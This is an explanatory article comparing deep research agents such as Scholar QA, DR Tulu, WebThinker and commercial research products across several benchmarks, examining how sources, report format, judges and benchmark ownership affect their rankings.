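Scholar QA searches academic papers, while many DeepResearch Bench tasks are about markets, products or current events. This mismatch probably affects its results on that benchmark.

Scholar QA's other results fit that explanation. It scored within a point of DR Tulu on ResearchQA, which also draws on academic literature. On HealthBench, which is not a test about the literature, it scored 32.0 against DR Tulu's 52.8.

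DR Tulu can search papers, search the web or open web pages. It used paper search about 90% of the time on ScholarQA-CS2, but on DeepResearch Bench it used the two web tools about 55% of the time. This flexibility may be why its rank fell less than Scholar QA's.

Web access can help even a simple system. QwQ-32B, an open model that received ten short Google results for each question, scored 40.3 on DeepResearch Bench, ahead of Scholar QA's 36.1. On ScholarQA-CS2, it scored less than half as high as Scholar QA, mainly because it gave no citations.

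Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu was built, evidently needed training to use DR Tulu's tools well. It scored 33.3 on DeepResearch Bench with ten Google results, but only 18.2 with DR Tulu's full set of tools and none of its training.

The systems differ in their models and in how they write, as well as in their sources, so the comparison with Scholar QA doesn't isolate the effect of sources. Scholar QA was furthest behind GPT-5 with OpenAI's search on insight (32.0 against 51.5) and closest on readability (38.9 against 48.5). It may have lacked the right sources to analyse, or it may have written a literature review when the task called for a recommendation. Giving Scholar QA web search and changing nothing else would help separate these explanations.

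Language could also affect the rankings. Half of the DeepResearch Bench tasks are in Chinese, so a system that works best in English would be at a disadvantage there.

### Does the format of the answer matter?

Systems score higher on all three benchmarks when they write a full report instead of a short answer, which helps explain why the benchmarks agree about weak systems. One version of WebThinker is useful for testing this effect because it has both a default mode and a report mode.

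| WebThinker mode | ScholarQA-CS2 | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 32.9 | 48.6 | 23.3 |
| Report | 46.7 | 74.2 | 40.6 |

Report mode raised scores by 14 to 26 points on every benchmark. The strong systems already write full reports, so this gain cannot explain why their ranking changes from one benchmark to another.

Answer length does not explain it either. On ScholarQA-CS2, OpenAI Deep Research's answers were about five times as long as Gemini 3 Pro's, yet the two scored within a point of each other on DeepResearch Bench. Scholar QA also wrote more than Gemini but scored 10 points lower there. These lengths are all from ScholarQA-CS2, though, and the systems may have written more or less on DeepResearch Bench.

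### Good at short answers, bad at reports

A system can be good at finding facts and still fail to write a usable report. Bragg and colleagues tested many of the same agents on both ScholarQA-CS2 and 75 multiple-choice questions from LitQA2, which tests obscure findings in biology papers.

| Agent | Model | ScholarQA-CS2 | LitQA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | GPT-5 | 79.8 ± 3.5 | 82.7 ± 8.6 |
| ReAct | o3 | 66.4 ± 3.0 | 80.0 ± 9.1 |
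| ReAct | GPT-5 mini | 26.7 ± 7.4 | 74.7 ± 9.9 |
| Smolagents Coder | GPT-5 mini | 57.3 ± 5.3 | 50.7 ± 11.4 |
| FutureHouse Falcon | Several | 77.6 ± 1.3 | 74.7 ± 9.9 |
| You.com research service | Unknown | 55.0 ± 2.2 | 8.0 ± 6.2 |

ReAct with GPT-5 mini equalled FutureHouse Falcon on LitQA2, which is multiple choice, but scored 51 points lower on ScholarQA-CS2, which tests report writing. In Smolagents Coder, an agent that uses its tools by writing code, the same model did much better at reports and much worse at multiple choice than it did in ReAct. So the model could write a reasonable report, and something about how it worked within ReAct must have caused the low score.

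The agent may have averaged only 26.7 because it often failed to submit a report that the judge could score, rather than because it wrote poor reports every time. The margin of error, 7.4 points either way for 100 questions, implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 38. With such a low average, the scores must have been very uneven. If two thirds of the answers had scored zero and the rest about 80, the average and the interval would be almost exactly what Bragg and colleagues report.

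The rank correlation is 0.56 across the 22 agents with both scores. Some of the disagreement must come from the subjects, since one test covers computer science and the other biology. Still, LitQA2 would be a poor way to choose a tool for literature reviews. You.com's service has the opposite mismatch, with a mediocre score for reports but almost no correct answers on LitQA2.

### Standings in 2026

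The most recent results come from different months and mostly from different systems, so they do not form a single ranking.

| Benchmark | Date of results | Leading scores |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 2025 | Scholar QA with tables and o3, 88.7; DR Tulu, 88.3 |
| ResearchQA | Late 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research, 79.2; GPT-5 with OpenAI's search, 78.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench | September 2026 | ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch, 56.0; cellcog-max, 55.8 |
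| *DRACO* | June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, 86.4; Claude Mythos Preview, 83.6 |

The first two rows are out of date. Bragg et al. and Shao et al. published their final papers in 2026, but they tested systems from 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have since had several successors.

The AstaBench leaderboard's overall ranking combines literature questions with coding, data analysis and complete research projects, so it can differ from a ranking on literature questions alone. In the paper, Ai2's general agent, Asta v0, led the overall ranking with 53.0, and ReAct with GPT-5 was second with 44.0. On ScholarQA-CS2, several specialised tools beat ReAct.

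The LongCat team's September 2026 tests are the most useful recent comparison of commercial products on DeepResearch Bench, and they ranked ChatGPT Deep Research above Claude Research and Gemini Deep Research. Older lists can mislead because they predate the new judge and the newer products. For example, Wizwand's *Report Synthesis on DeepResearch Bench (DRB)* (2026), which collects scores from papers, ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first in May with a score of 50.6.

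The *DRACO* scores need even more caution. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, notes that Anthropic tested its own models and used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, as the judge. Anthropic also allowed Mythos 5 about a million tokens (pieces of text) per task. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the original paper.

#### Does the disagreement persist?

The rankings differ in at least one case. In February 2026, *DRACO* ranked Perplexity Deep Research first overall and in every subject area, ahead of the latest products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In Shao and colleagues' earlier comparison, Perplexity trailed OpenAI Deep Research on all three benchmarks.

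Perplexity may have improved in the meantime. But it also created *DRACO*, and the tasks come from requests to its own product, so they probably resemble what its developers had been working to improve. *DRBench Pro*, a later benchmark from another team, published in November 2026, has the older order. On a sample of 24 tasks, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research covered 52.2% of the rubric and Perplexity's agent 47.1%. With so few tasks, the five-point gap could be chance, and o3 was an old model by then.

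In the same sample, a model's score also depended on the software around it. DeepSeek V4 Flash covered 45.4% in the benchmark's own, simpler setup, but 57.1% in LangChain's Open Deep Research, a free program for running research agents. The higher score beat that of o3 Deep Research. A ranking of models can therefore differ from a ranking of the products built on them.

Whether the top systems of late 2026 would change places between ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearch Bench is harder to say, because the leaders in the table above come from different line-ups. Several papers from 2026 do test the same agents on more than one benchmark, but they use different parts of each:

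| Paper | DeepResearch Bench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (May) | 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 as judge | 776 questions |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* (June) | 50 English tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 200 questions |

In August, *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) used only 100 ResearchQA questions. Each paper can fairly compare its own systems, but combining results across papers would confuse differences between agents with differences between tests.

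Those differences can be large. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 66.7 on ResearchQA in Shao and colleagues' tests but 71.7 in a result listed by Wizwand's *Agentic Reasoning on ResearchQA (test)* (2026). That five-point difference is slightly larger than the gap between first and sixth place in the comparison of seven systems.
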